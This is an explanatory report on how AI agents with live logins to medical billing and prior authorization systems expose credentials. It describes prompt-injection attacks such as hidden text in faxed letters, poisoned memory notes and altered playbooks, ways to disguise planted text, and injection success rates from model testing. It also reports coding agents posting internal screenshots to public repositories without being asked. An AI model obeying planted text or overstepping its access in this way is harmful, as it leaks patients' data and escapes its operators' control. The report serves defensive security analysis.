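# Credential exposure when AI agents hold live access to medical billing and prior authorization systems

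## What billing and prior authorization agents do

Billing and prior authorization agents are AI systems that handle the paperwork between medical providers and health insurers. Each agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a database or a programming interface. Agents need working logins to insurers' websites, patient records and billing software to do this work. Hospitals, clinics and their contractors supply the logins and let the agents run for hours or days at a time. The agents also read documents that outsiders wrote, and text planted in such a document can redirect an agent while it is still logged in. The harm to the hospital and its patients then depends largely on which systems and records the agent can access.

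Most of this activity takes place in the United States, where providers deal with many separate insurers. Prior authorization is the approval a provider must get from an insurer before a treatment or drug in order to be paid for it. In claims review, which usually happens after the care, the insurer decides whether to pay and how much (KFF, *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*, 2026). In a June letter to federal health officials, the American Hospital Association called prior authorization one of the most significant administrative challenges in health care (AHA, 2026). Physicians who answered the American Medical Association's 2025 survey reported an average of 40 requests a week, which took 13 hours of physician and staff time. These figures come from Skyvern's *Prior Authorization Automation*, a guide by the chief executive of a company that sells browser agents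 for this work.

### One MRI, from order to payment

Ms. Rowe, a fictional patient, is 68 and has a Medicare Advantage plan (private insurance that replaces traditional Medicare). Her doctor orders a knee MRI, and the clinic gives the paperwork to an agent.

The agent first checks the patient's coverage. It reads her member number in the clinic's electronic health record and sends an eligibility inquiry to the insurer through a clearinghouse, a company that passes claims and related transactions between providers and insurers. So far the agent has only read information and has changed nothing at the insurer. It then logs in to the payer portal, the insurer's website where a provider's staff check coverage, request authorization and follow claims. There it looks up whether a knee MRI needs approval and which documents the insurer requires.

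This MRI does need approval. The agent goes back to the health record and reads the doctor's notes, an earlier X-ray report and a letter from Ms. Rowe's physical therapist. The letter came by fax from outside the clinic.

The agent then fills in the portal's form with her identifiers, the doctor's details, the procedure and diagnosis codes, and the answers to the insurer's clinical questions, and attaches the records. Skyvern advises customers to have the agent stop at the review page and to start a separate submission step only after an authorized employee has checked the request, but a clinic can ignore this advice. After submission, the agent copies the reference number from the confirmation page into the clinic's own billing system. If the browser times out just after the agent clicks submit, trying again without checking whether the first request went through may file a duplicate.

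Over the next few days the agent checks the portal for the request's status. Ms. Rowe's insurer must answer a standard request within seven calendar days and an urgent one within 72 hours, under a rule that CMS (2024), the US Medicare and Medicaid agency, has applied since January 2026. The insurer may approve the request, deny it, or ask for more information. If it asks for more, the agent reads the health record again and writes the answer in the portal. When the approval arrives, the agent writes its number and end date into the health record.

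After the scan, the agent reads the record of the visit and writes a claim in the billing system, which sends it to the clearinghouse, which forwards it to the insurer. The agent later checks the claim's status through the clearinghouse or the portal, reads the remittance advice (the insurer's statement of what it paid and why), and enters the payment in the billing system. If the insurer refuses the claim, the agent reads the reason, drafts an appeal, and sometimes telephones the insurer. Adonis, a company that builds agents to pursue denied claims, makes tens of thousands of automated calls to insurers each week for its clients, according to *3 ways AI is changing the healthcare revenue cycle* (Gayton, 2026).

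### From a stored login to a loss

For one MRI, the agent needed access to four systems: the health record, the payer portal, the clearinghouse and the billing system. Each required a credential, which is anything that proves a right of access, such as a password, key, token, one-time-code secret or logged-in session. The agent spent perhaps a few minutes in the portal during a week of waiting. If its login worked all week and keeps working for the next patient, the agent has standing access, which is access that stays valid between tasks.

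Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads that the model then follows as an instruction. Suppose the physical therapist's letter contains a line in white type on a white page, invisible to the clinic's staff, that tells the model to copy the clinic's patient list into a form on an outside website. The model receives both the letter and the clinic's real instructions as text, and it may act on either. If it follows the planted line, it becomes a hijacked agent, meaning one that follows an attacker's instruction while still using its own valid logins. In the health record system, the request for the patient list looks like ordinary work from a known account. *Health care's emerging risk*, an Axios report (Bettelheim, 2026), cites experts who raised the possibility that an outsider could take over a physician's bot and have it look up sensitive information across clinical systems.

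The attack involves a stored login, hostile text, an action by the agent and a resulting loss. In Ms. Rowe's case, the action was reading data, and the loss would be a leak of protected health information, the identifiable patient data covered by the US privacy law HIPAA. An agent with write access could also file a false request or alter a payment. Models follow planted instructions only some of the time, but a single success could expose every patient's record if the agent's login can open them all.

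### Why agents work through websites built for people

Electronic alternatives to the portal have existed for years. They use X12, a family of fixed formats for the messages that providers' and insurers' computers exchange, usually through a clearinghouse. The table pairs the formats listed in DataSpring's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chartbook Module* with figures from CAQH, an industry body whose yearly index tracks how medical plans carry out each transaction.

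| Transaction | X12 format | Fully electronic share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility check | 270/271 | 96% |
| Claim submission | 837 | 98% |
| Prior authorization | 278 | 40% |
| Attachments (such as medical records) | 275 | 24% |

Almost all claims are submitted electronically, but a smaller share of prior authorization requests are. The bottom row suggests one reason. A request for an MRI usually needs clinical evidence, and when that evidence can't be sent with the electronic request, someone has to send it another way. CAQH (2026) estimates that an X12 278 request saves a provider 15 minutes compared with fax, email or mail.

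The rest of the work goes through portals, fax and phone. Before language models, providers automated portals with scripts that followed fixed steps and found each field by its identifier in the page's code. When an insurer renamed a field or moved the upload page, the script stopped working until someone repaired it, and a practice that dealt with a dozen insurers had a dozen scripts to maintain. The vendor Skyvern says its agent instead combines screenshots, the page's underlying structure and a language model to work out which box is for the member number, wherever the insurer has put it. The appeal is that an agent can use any portal an employee can, without the insurer building anything.

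That convenience creates security risks. The agent signs in where employees do, so in practice it needs a username, a password and often a second factor (the next section covers how agents get and keep these). It also has to interpret whatever is on the page, so it reads far more free text than a script that looks for one field.

Portals also serve as a fallback when the electronic route fails. In February 2024 a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a large clearinghouse, disrupted claims and payments across the country and affected about 193 million people. CAQH reports that providers and insurers moved traffic to other clearinghouses and relied more on portals and manual work until the connections came back. No AI agent was involved in the attack, but it gives hospitals a practical reason to keep their portal logins active even where an electronic connection exists.

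### The electronic route that opens in 2027

CMS is trying to move prior authorization off the portals. Its 2024 rule requires certain insurers to offer a Prior Authorization API, a programming interface that a provider's software can query directly. The API uses FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data over the web. It must list the services the insurer covers, identify the documents a request needs, and accept the request. It must also return an approval with its end date, a denial with a specific reason, or a request for more information. Insurers must generally comply by January 1, 2027, though the date varies by type of insurer.

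If Ms. Rowe's clinic could use this interface, the agent would not have to search web pages to learn whether a knee MRI needs approval. It would also probably use a token instead of an employee's portal password, because the rule's required standards include SMART App Launch and OpenID Connect. A token is a string that grants specified access for a set time, while a portal password usually has no such limits.

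The rule covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program and plans on the federal insurance exchanges, but not most employer insurance. It also excludes drugs. It applies to insurers and does not require providers to connect, though CMS has added a reporting measure to encourage them. Under that measure, clinicians and hospitals in certain Medicare programs must attest that they used such an interface in 2027, and a single request is enough for a "yes".

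Insurers that build the new interface may leave the older X12 278 format out of it, because the Department of Health and Human Services has said it will not enforce the HIPAA requirement against them. They may also combine the two. For the next few years, a provider may therefore find an X12 connection at one insurer, a FHIR interface at another and only a website at a third.

A second rule would close some of these gaps. On April 10, 2026, CMS (2026) proposed to extend electronic prior authorization to drugs, with most deadlines on October 1, 2027. The proposal would also make FHIR the HIPAA standard for prior authorization transactions. That standard would apply to every health plan, clearinghouse and provider that exchanges these requests electronically, including plans the 2024 rule does not cover. They would have 24 months from the final rule's effective date to comply, except small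 health plans, which would have 36. Providers that do not send requests electronically would not have to change. The drug provisions were still a proposal in October 2026, according to Skyvern.

Few organizations are ready even for the first deadline. TechTarget's *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (2026) describes a November survey by the Workgroup for Electronic Data Interchange, an industry group, in which one insurer in ten was fully prepared and 17% had not started. Among providers, fewer than a tenth had finished and 7% had no plans to begin. The provider numbers are probably rough, since the group's February survey drew 86 responses, only 5% of them from providers (Sohail, 2026, *January 1 Won’t End Prior Authorization Work in Your Office*).

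Sohail, a co-founder of the health technology company Allyzent, expects practices to spend much of 2027 managing a mix of electronic connections, portals, fax and phone. Skyvern makes a similar forecast, though it has an obvious interest in portals surviving. The text of the rule supports both forecasts, so agents with portal logins will still be in use well after January.

### How far deployment has gone

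The most direct figures on agents come from a 2026 survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials for Imprivata, a digital security company. Bettelheim reports that 28% of their organizations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. Seventy-two percent of respondents said people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal IT approval.

Imprivata sells access-security products, and in 2026 it launched one that it says lets hospitals limit or revoke an agent's access in real time. It therefore has a commercial interest in a survey that finds many agents and little oversight. The 72% figure covers AI tools as well as agents, and it is the share of officials who know of unapproved deployments, not the share of deployments that lack approval.

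Independent figures point to wide use of AI but cover agents much less. In the closest comparison, HIT Consultant (2025) reported that KLAS Research, which studies health technology, found only one organization using agentic AI in 2025 among those it interviewed. Real growth over the year may explain some of the gap between this finding and the 28% figure, but some surely comes from different respondents and different definitions of an agent.

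In survey data from the summer of 2025, DataSpring found that 24% of medical providers and 58% of hospitals used AI of any kind. Prior authorization was the most common transaction they used it for, at 53%, evidently of those that used AI at all. Every medical-provider percentage in the chart of transactions is a multiple of one thirty-sixth, so the base may be as small as 36 respondents. In a survey of 120 US health systems by the research firm Eliciting Insights, 75% used at least one AI application in 2026, up from 59% a year earlier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*. A note-taking tool with no access to any portal would count as AI use in both surveys.

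Insurers are also automating their work. KFF cites a survey by state insurance regulators in which 84% of 93 insurers said they used AI or machine learning, for tasks that include prior authorization. A request prepared by one model may therefore reach another before anyone at the insurer reads it.

Large hospitals are starting to use these agents. Mount Sinai Health System in New York is bringing them into its claims work. Salonia Brown, its revenue cycle vice president, discussed the effort in an Adonis-branded interview series and warned that a hospital that adds AI without clear workflows and someone accountable for exceptions is "digitizing dysfunction". Nobody appears to have published an independent count of billing and prior authorization agents that hold live logins. Imprivata's 28% is best read as a rough figure for agents of every kind.

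Unapproved tools may matter even if there are few of them. In 2024 an Otter meeting agent joined a call of hospital physicians in Ontario using only an old recurring calendar invitation, with no attacker involved. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital. A billing agent that an employee sets up without telling the IT department probably uses that employee's login rather than an account of its own.

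## How the agent obtains and stores its logins

A billing agent can use an employee's login, a portal account that the clinic sets up for it, or an account that an IT department issues to software. Asteroid is a company that sells browser agents for prior authorization. According to *Automating prior authorization with AI browser agents* (Locatelli, 2026), its customers supply their own portal credentials, and Asteroid keeps them in an encrypted vault.

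Wherever the login comes from, the agent's operator has to store the password in a form that software can decrypt, because the agent must enter the real password at every login. An insurer's website only has to check the password, so it can store a salted hash, a scrambled value that can't be read back. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, guidance from the US standards agency, requires websites to store passwords only in this form. The guidance is mandatory for federal agencies and optional for private insurers.

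### What a copied credential allows

The agent's credentials differ in who could use a stolen copy and for how long. The entries below describe typical arrangements, but individual portals and record systems vary.

| Credential | Who can use a copy | What makes the copy useless |
|---|---|---|
| Portal password | Anyone with a browser, if the portal asks for nothing else | A password change |
| One-time-code secret | Anyone who also has the password | Enrolling a new secret at the portal |
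| Shared inbox or phone for codes | Anyone who can read it and has the password, or can reset it | Cutting off the reader's access |
| Browser session | Anyone who loads it into another browser, unless the portal ties it to one device | Logout or expiry |
| Clearinghouse account | Anyone who can pass the clearinghouse's login checks | A new password or key |
| Service account in the health record | Anyone who can connect to the record system, which may require being inside the hospital's network | Disabling the account or changing its secret |
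| Client key for an interface | Anyone who has the key file | Removing the key from the insurer's list of accepted keys |

A stolen password can work for a long time if nobody notices the theft. NIST tells websites to make users change passwords only when there is evidence of a compromise, not on a schedule.

An authenticator app generates one-time codes from a secret key that lasts much longer than any code. The app and the portal share this key from the time the clinic sets up the app. The app feeds the key and the current time into a cryptographic function and shortens the output, often to six digits. The portal does the same calculation and compares the codes. The NIST guidance requires the time value to change at least every two minutes and the portal to accept each code only once. A thief therefore has very little time to use a copied code but, with the key, could generate every future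 code.

Many portals send the code by email or text message instead. NIST prohibits sending codes by email and restricts sending them over the phone network, but insurers' portals do both. A thief who gets into the inbox can read the codes and may also find password-reset links.

After a login, the portal gives the browser a cookie, a string that the browser sends back with every later request. The portal treats whoever sends that string as logged in, so a thief with a copied cookie doesn't need the password or a login code. The copy usually stops working when the session ends.

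Accounts meant for software tend to give wider access than portal passwords. A portal password opens one insurer's site, but a clearinghouse account may let its holder send claims and eligibility inquiries to every insurer the clinic bills through that clearinghouse. A service account in the health record system belongs to a program, so there is usually no employee to enter a login code, and the hospital may have given the account access to all patients' records.

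A client key is the credential most likely to become common as insurers open the interfaces due in 2027. The clinic's software uses the key to prove its identity and receives a token in return. NIST distinguishes keys that software can export from keys that must stay inside protected hardware. A thief can't copy a key that never leaves the hardware, although a hijacked agent may still be able to use it.

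### Silna Health's login system

Silna Health, a company that handles prior authorizations for medical providers, has published an unusually detailed account of how its agents log in. Prasad and Campbell's *Autonomous Browser Agents in the Enterprise* reports that agents submit nearly a fifth of Silna's authorization requests, and that this volume grew sevenfold in a year.

Suppose Ms. Rowe's clinic used Silna for her knee MRI. Silna's software would start a new browser in a container, an isolated environment that it destroys after the session. It would tie the session to her clinic, and database rules would block access to other providers' data. A browser policy would restrict the browser to the insurer's portal domain.

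The agent then calls a tool that fetches the clinic's username and password for the portal from encrypted storage and returns them. From that point, the password is part of the model's context, which is the text and images the model receives as it works.

Most portals then require another form of verification. If the portal uses an authenticator app, Silna stores the secret used to generate the codes and produces one when the agent needs it. A tool enters the code and clicks "verify" in a single action, so that the code doesn't expire while the model generates its next action. Silna also has tools for handling text messages sent to a phone number it controls and for answering security questions, such as the name of a first pet.

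Emailed codes were harder, because several agents might be logging in to the same portal at once and all the codes went to one shared inbox. An agent could easily pick up another agent's code. Silna added a lock so that one agent triggers the email, waits for it, extracts the code and finishes logging in before the next agent can start. If something goes wrong, the lock expires after five minutes. The lock prevents mix-ups among agents, but anyone who gets into the inbox can still read every code that arrives.

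Silna started with one login for each combination of portal, provider and insurer. When agents worked in parallel, some portals ended a session if the same login was used elsewhere, and others limited login attempts, so if five agents tried at once, four would fail. For these portals, Silna now keeps a pool of logins. An agent leases one for its session, waiting if none is free, and returns it afterwards whether or not the work succeeded.

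Pooling adds to the clinic's standing access. Prasad and Campbell describe no password change between leases, so anyone who copied a password during one session could probably still use it after the lease ended, and the insurer would see only a familiar account signing in.

The separation between providers is the strongest part of the design. An agent hijacked while working for Ms. Rowe's clinic shouldn't be able to fetch another clinic's password, which matters at a company that holds logins for many clinics. But Prasad and Campbell report no security test of this separation. Locatelli describes a similar arrangement at Asteroid, where agents handle authenticator and emailed codes, but doesn't say whether the model sees the password.

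### Storing both factors together

Two-factor login is supposed to make a thief steal two separate things, such as a password and a phone. An agent that works overnight can't rely on an employee to read a code from a phone, so its operator usually stores the secret that generates the codes along with the password, and anyone who breaks into that storage gets both.

1Password is a password manager that can also generate login codes. *1Password and 2FA* (Barker, 2023) describes using a password and code from the same device as two-step verification rather than true two-factor authentication, because the factors must be separate and distinct. 1Password staff have made the same point on the company's forum, while noting that each code still works only once.

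Barker still defends storing passwords and one-time codes together, arguing that two steps are better than a password alone and that a separate authenticator app on the same device adds protection only in the unlikely case that an attacker has the login to the password manager but doesn't control the device. 1Password has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it is reasonable for one person's accounts. The argument is weaker for a company like Silna, whose store of logins for many providers is a much more valuable target.

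How well the second factor works depends on how the attacker gets in. If the password leaks from a saved transcript but the code secret stays in storage, the portal's request for a code will still stop an outsider who tries the password. Silna's combined code tool helps here because it doesn't require showing the secret to the model. If the attacker instead hijacks the agent, the second factor offers almost no protection, because the agent can call the login tool or may already be logged in.

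### What zero data retention prevents

Silna's agents receive passwords, so its model providers receive them too. Prasad and Campbell make too strong a claim when they write that the company's zero data retention policies with those providers "ensured that credential leakage would not occur."

A zero data retention agreement limits what the provider stores. Under its *API and data retention* terms, Anthropic doesn't store customer data after returning the model's response, except where needed to comply with the law or prevent misuse. OpenAI makes a similar promise for prompts and responses in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Such an agreement reduces one risk, since a thief who later breaks into the provider's storage should find no password there.

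But a hijacked agent can leak the password while it is working. If a planted instruction tells the model to type the password into a message field, the model can do so, and the password would remain in the message even after the provider deleted its copy of the exchange. Silna's domain lock is more useful than deletion against this attack because it limits where the browser can go, though it doesn't stop the agent from typing the password somewhere on the portal.

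Anthropic's agreement also excludes data processed by third-party websites and tools. Anthropic keeps transcripts from its managed agent service until the customer deletes them, and if its systems flag a session for a policy violation, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. When an agent uses Anthropic's tool for operating a computer, the screenshots stay in the customer's environment, and the customer has to protect them.

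AI vendors can also change their retention terms. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, including for most customers that had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 among these models and exempts organizations that Anthropic has told are eligible. By default, no employee can read the retained conversations. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from specific customers for specific models, with written notice. It would then keep the content in encrypted logs, which employees couldn't review unless the law required it.

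A clinic that has signed a privacy agreement for health data can't assume that the provider deletes everything. Anthropic, for example, offers its HIPAA-ready service as an alternative to zero retention, with safeguards for data that it may keep.

Prasad and Campbell don't name the models Silna now uses, so these exceptions may not affect it. Even if the provider kept nothing, the hijacked agent would still be a problem. To avoid that problem, Silna would have to keep the password away from the model, for example with a credential broker that adds the password to the login request.

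### Where copies end up

Encrypted storage protects the original password, but each login can create more copies, and Silna's own database is a likely place for one. Silna saves the result of every tool call there before the agent continues, so that a crash doesn't lose work. Fetching a password appears to be an ordinary tool call, so the password would be saved too unless Silna masks it, and Prasad and Campbell don't mention masking.

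The model's context can also store a login. Silna keeps recent screenshots and actions in the context and summarizes or drops older material, mainly to keep the agent focused. Dropping a password from the context reduces the chance that a later planted instruction will extract it, but a summary could retain the password.

Silna records video of every agent session and can replay it frame by frame months later. Portals usually mask passwords, but the video may show answers to security questions, emailed codes, and patient records. The recordings help explain disputed submissions, but they are also a large collection of patient data that someone has to protect.

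Images can also leave the organization without any attack. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security firm Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images that coding agents had posted publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The images came from developers at over 300 organizations. At one large manufacturer, a developer asked an agent to verify a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent couldn't attach images to the code review from its command line, so it created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted screenshots there, including billing records for a utility company. The manufacturer's security team missed the leak because the agent ran on the employee's laptop, outside the manufacturer's GitHub organization.

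Some agents also keep a memory, a set of notes they read in later sessions. If an agent writes down a password to save time, the password can return to the model's context each time the agent reads the note. Agents can also save bad methods. At a software vendor in the Glow Labs investigation, more than a dozen agents saved the public posting technique as a reusable skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

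Secrets can also end up in configuration files when a user approves a command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks permission before running a new command. If the user chooses "allow always", it writes the exact command to a settings file, as the AI security company Lakera explains. Any password in the command is saved too, and a developer may later publish the file with the rest of the project. The security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in these files in public repositories, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026). Apiiro found another 1,160 in shared settings, saved chat transcripts and the repositories' version histories.

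Deleting a secret from a file may not remove it from the machine. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code stores the user's login session and the settings for connected tools in a separate file, and automatically keeps the five most recent backups of its configuration files. An old key could remain in any of those backups.

These examples come from software development, partly because researchers can search public repositories but not a hospital's private logs. We can't infer from them how often billing agents leave passwords in files. But the mechanisms don't depend on the type of work, and a developer may well use one of these coding tools to build a billing agent.

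### An audit of nine agents

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a healthcare technology company's inspection of its own machines, which ran nine agents in production. The company's subsidiaries serve large hospital networks. Each agent had its own virtual machine and used OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. Maiti is a vice president at Commure, a health technology company, and the paper calls the system "our production fleet", so this is an insider's account, not an outside audit.

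On March 11, 2026, another AI agent, with administrative access to all nine machines, searched their shell files, command histories, configuration files and workspaces for exposed secrets. It also checked who could read the files. There were four high-severity findings, on three machines:

- One agent's shell file, a script that runs when a command-line session starts, exported 12 keys. They included a GitHub access token and credentials for Amazon's Bedrock service, through which the agents reached their language model.
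- The same agent's main configuration file, which held its stored credentials, was readable by any process on the machine.
- A second agent's configuration file had the same problem.
- A third agent's shell file contained a Bedrock key.

The other six machines had no finding above low severity. The company fixed all four problems the same day by removing the keys from the shell files and restricting access to the configuration files. The paper reports that four medium-severity findings, about tokens and settings scattered through workspace files on two machines, were still open.

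A few details make the six clean machines less reassuring. The company had already tightened file permissions in its standard machine image in February, weeks before the audit found readable files. It also saved backups of the shell files when it removed the keys from them, and Maiti doesn't mention replacing the keys. Keys in those backups, or in any other copy made before the cleanup, might therefore still work.

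File permissions stop other accounts on the machine from reading an agent's credentials, but the agent itself must be able to read them. If planted text hijacks an agent that can run shell commands, the agent can open the credential file however strict the permissions are. OpenClaw keeps credentials in configuration files by design, so this risk applies to the clean machines too.

Nine machines at one company are too few to estimate an industry-wide rate, and the paper's examples involve code, messaging and monitoring services more than payer portals. The audit does show that a health technology company with a security program can leave working keys in ordinary files.

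### Leaks in agent skills

A much larger study, *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), examined skills, which are add-ons that people install in their agents. A skill is a package of written instructions for the model, often with scripts that it can run. The study sampled 17,022 skills, a tenth of the 170,226 in a snapshot of SkillsMP, a public marketplace.

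The researchers searched the sample of skills for words and patterns associated with credentials, then for signs of risky handling, such as code that printed a key or sent it over the network. That left 3,156 skills, which they ran in isolated containers with Claude Code and fake credentials. Each fake credential carried a marker unique to the skill, so the researchers could trace where it went.

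The researchers gave each skill three ordinary runs and three hostile runs, in which the material it processed contained a hostile instruction, such as a web page telling the model to output the key. They flagged a skill for review if it showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or in any hostile run. Three of the researchers reviewed the 1,427 flagged skills and cleared 907, mostly because sending the credential was a declared and necessary part of the skill's job.

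The remaining 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, had 1,708 security issues. The researchers judged 83 of these skills malicious. The other 437 leaked through carelessness, and most of their problems were mundane:

| Cause of accidental leaks | Issues | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials in printed output, logs or responses | 1,007 | 352 |
| Credentials written into code, documents or settings | 249 | 107 |
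| Credentials passed in commands or web addresses | 110 | 77 |
| Credentials left in temporary files, caches or command histories | 5 | 5 |

Printed output is the largest category because developers often have a script print values while they test it, and agent frameworks add that output to the model's context. In an ordinary program, the values would appear on the developer's screen. One skill for Google's office software printed both its access token and the refresh token used to obtain new ones. An attacker could then ask the agent to show the tokens, or plant that request in a document. A script that logs in to a payer portal would expose its password in the same way if a developer left in a line that prints it.

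The study also found a web-scraping skill that contained a copy of its developer's browser session. Everyone who installed the skill received the session cookie, which held several login tokens, and the skill attached that cookie to every request by default.

In 237 of the 520 affected skills, the credential leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs and in at least one hostile run. An operator who tested such a skill only on normal work could easily conclude that it was safe. Chen and colleagues also report that 466 of the skills leak during normal execution, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 237. The counts from the separate runs are probably more reliable.

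The 3.1% figure applies to one marketplace in February 2026, and the researchers don't report medical billing skills separately. Their code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and could miss a secret that passed from one variable to another, so the true share in that marketplace may be higher. A hospital that writes its own tools and reviews them carefully might have a lower rate.

After the researchers reported the problems, many developers removed credentials from their code, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, copies of a project that other people maintain. A developer can't delete a credential from someone else's copy, so the reliable remedy is to cancel it with the service that issued it.

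## How hostile text reaches the agent, and how often it is obeyed

Most software keeps commands separate from the data it works on. When a clerk types a patient's name into a well-written billing program, the program sends the database a fixed command and passes the name separately. The database stores the name and never runs it, even if the name looks like a database command.

An agent's software joins the operator's standing instructions, the clinic's request and the pages the agent has opened into one sequence of text, and the language model works out its next action from all of it. Markers show which part came from the clinic and which from a document, and developers train models to obey the clinic and treat the document as reading material. This makes a model less likely to follow an instruction planted in a document, but it can still do so because the planted instruction is part of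 the text that determines its next action.

According to Superalign, an AI security blog, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may never fully solve prompt injection within the model itself, because current designs can't reliably separate data from instructions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025.

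Billing work adds a difficulty because outsiders often write instructions that the agent should follow. The clinic may need to follow instructions in a denial letter to resubmit a claim with the surgeon's notes, or instructions on a portal to use a different form. An agent that ignored every instruction in a document couldn't do the job. The agent has to judge whether "send the records to this number" is a normal step, often based on little more than the wording and the rest of the case.

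### Who can write to the agent

An attacker needs to get text into something the agent will read. The table lists the main ways to do this, though the details vary by clinic.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | Which work it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Faxed records | Anyone with the clinic's fax number | Usually one patient's case |
| Uploaded PDFs | Patients, other clinics, and anyone else whose files the staff upload | Each case that includes the file |
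| Denial letters | The insurer, or someone who forges its letters | Usually one claim |
| Portal messages | The insurer's staff and software, or someone who breaks into the portal | One request, or every clinic that sees a general notice |
| Playbooks | Clinic staff, the agent's vendor, and sometimes the agent | Every case that uses the playbook |
| The agent's memory | The agent, drawing on whatever it has read | Every later session that loads the note |

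Fax is probably the easiest way to get hostile text to the agent. The sender doesn't need an account or a stolen password, and clinics expect faxes from people they have never dealt with. But a fax machine sends only a picture of the page, so white type on a white background, as in Ms. Rowe's letter, would be lost. A faxed instruction has to be visible, perhaps as small print at the foot of a page. White type would survive in a PDF, because software can extract the text whatever its color.

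A playbook is a written procedure that the agent reads before it starts, such as the steps for requesting an MRI from a particular insurer. Few people can edit one, so an attacker would probably need an employee's login or access to the vendor's systems. But an altered playbook would affect every request that uses it, far more than a single outside document would. The agent is also supposed to follow its playbooks, so training a model to distrust outside documents does little to prevent this attack.

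If an agent keeps notes between sessions, a single hostile fax can affect its later work. A line planted in the fax might tell the agent to save a note that an insurer now wants copies of all records sent to a new address. The agent may load that note weeks later while working for a different patient. An employee who reviewed the later session would see the agent following its own note and would find no hostile document.

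Hostile text can also enter through the add-on skills that Chen and colleagues studied, because whoever writes a skill writes instructions for every agent that installs it.

### How attackers disguise planted text

The attacker has to keep staff from noticing the text and still get the model to act on it. The attacker can simply use tiny print or put the text in a part of the file that people rarely open, such as the comments. In a patient record of hundreds of pages, the attacker may not need to hide it at all.

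Hostile text usually imitates a message from a source with some authority, such as an insurer or the IT department. It is also more likely to work if it asks for something that looks like part of the agent's job. A billing agent sends records to other organizations all day, so an instruction to send one more copy for "secondary review" is less conspicuous than an instruction to delete files. An attacker can also split the instruction between two documents so that neither looks suspicious alone.

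An attacker does not need to know which clinic will read the document. Anthropic describes a hypothetical attacker who sends one email with a hidden instruction to a thousand inboxes, where it can hijack any agent that summarizes the mail. A referral letter could work much the same way.

### Current attack rates

The best public measurements come from system cards, the documents AI developers publish about the testing of a new model. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a test by Gray Swan, an AI security company that runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents with planted text. Gray Swan selected 1,804 competition attacks that worked well across several models and replayed them in 37 scenarios. The attacks were meant to make agents leak private data, destroy data, take over systems or make unintended payments.

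A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The 15-attempt rate was 4.1% when the agent worked through a graphical interface, clicking and typing on a screen as a person would. It was 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when the agent called tools directly. For billing, the 4.1% figure is more relevant than the average because an agent in a payer portal works mostly through a graphical interface.

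An earlier version of the test, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July.

| Model | Version of the test | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | 2.0% |
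| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Opus 5 appears twice, and its 15-attempt rate more than doubled in two months. Gray Swan had added newer attacks and scenarios, and the September test also sent some requests to an older model, as explained below. Rates from the two versions of the test therefore can't be compared directly.

The comparison between developers also needs care. Anthropic helped build the benchmark and has an interest in the result. Gray Swan tested the other developers' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards, and OpenAI has released its GPT-6 models since the July test. Still, the gap is large. In September the most resistant model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a 15-attempt rate of 9.2%, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%.

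Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. But Anthropic also warns there that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. This may be related to a change in how the model handles pasted text in user messages, which Anthropic's guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists among the differences from Opus 5. If so, a clerk who pastes a denial letter into a request would take a greater risk than one who lets the agent open the letter as a separate file.

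Companies that process thousands of routine requests may prefer a cheaper model, but price is a poor guide to how well a model resists hostile text. GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna did worse than the more capable Sol, with 15-attempt rates of 30.4% and 43.9%. Yet Gemini 3.7 Flash belongs to Google's faster, cheaper line. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a large improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. A clinic would need to know which model its vendor uses to learn much from these numbers.

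Other tests are less reassuring. PromptArmor, a security company, built a benchmark around longer business tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. In *FrontierBreach*, the company reports successful attacks against leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says no other known benchmark has successfully attacked. PromptArmor benefits when customers worry about attacks, but its tasks are closer in length to a week-long prior authorization than short test scenarios are.

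### The 0% browser result

The July card also contains the figure that drew the most attention. The Decoder reported that attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 succeeded zero percent of the time across 129 test scenarios. That is correct only with Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on. The card gives both sets of results, shown here for models with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before acting:

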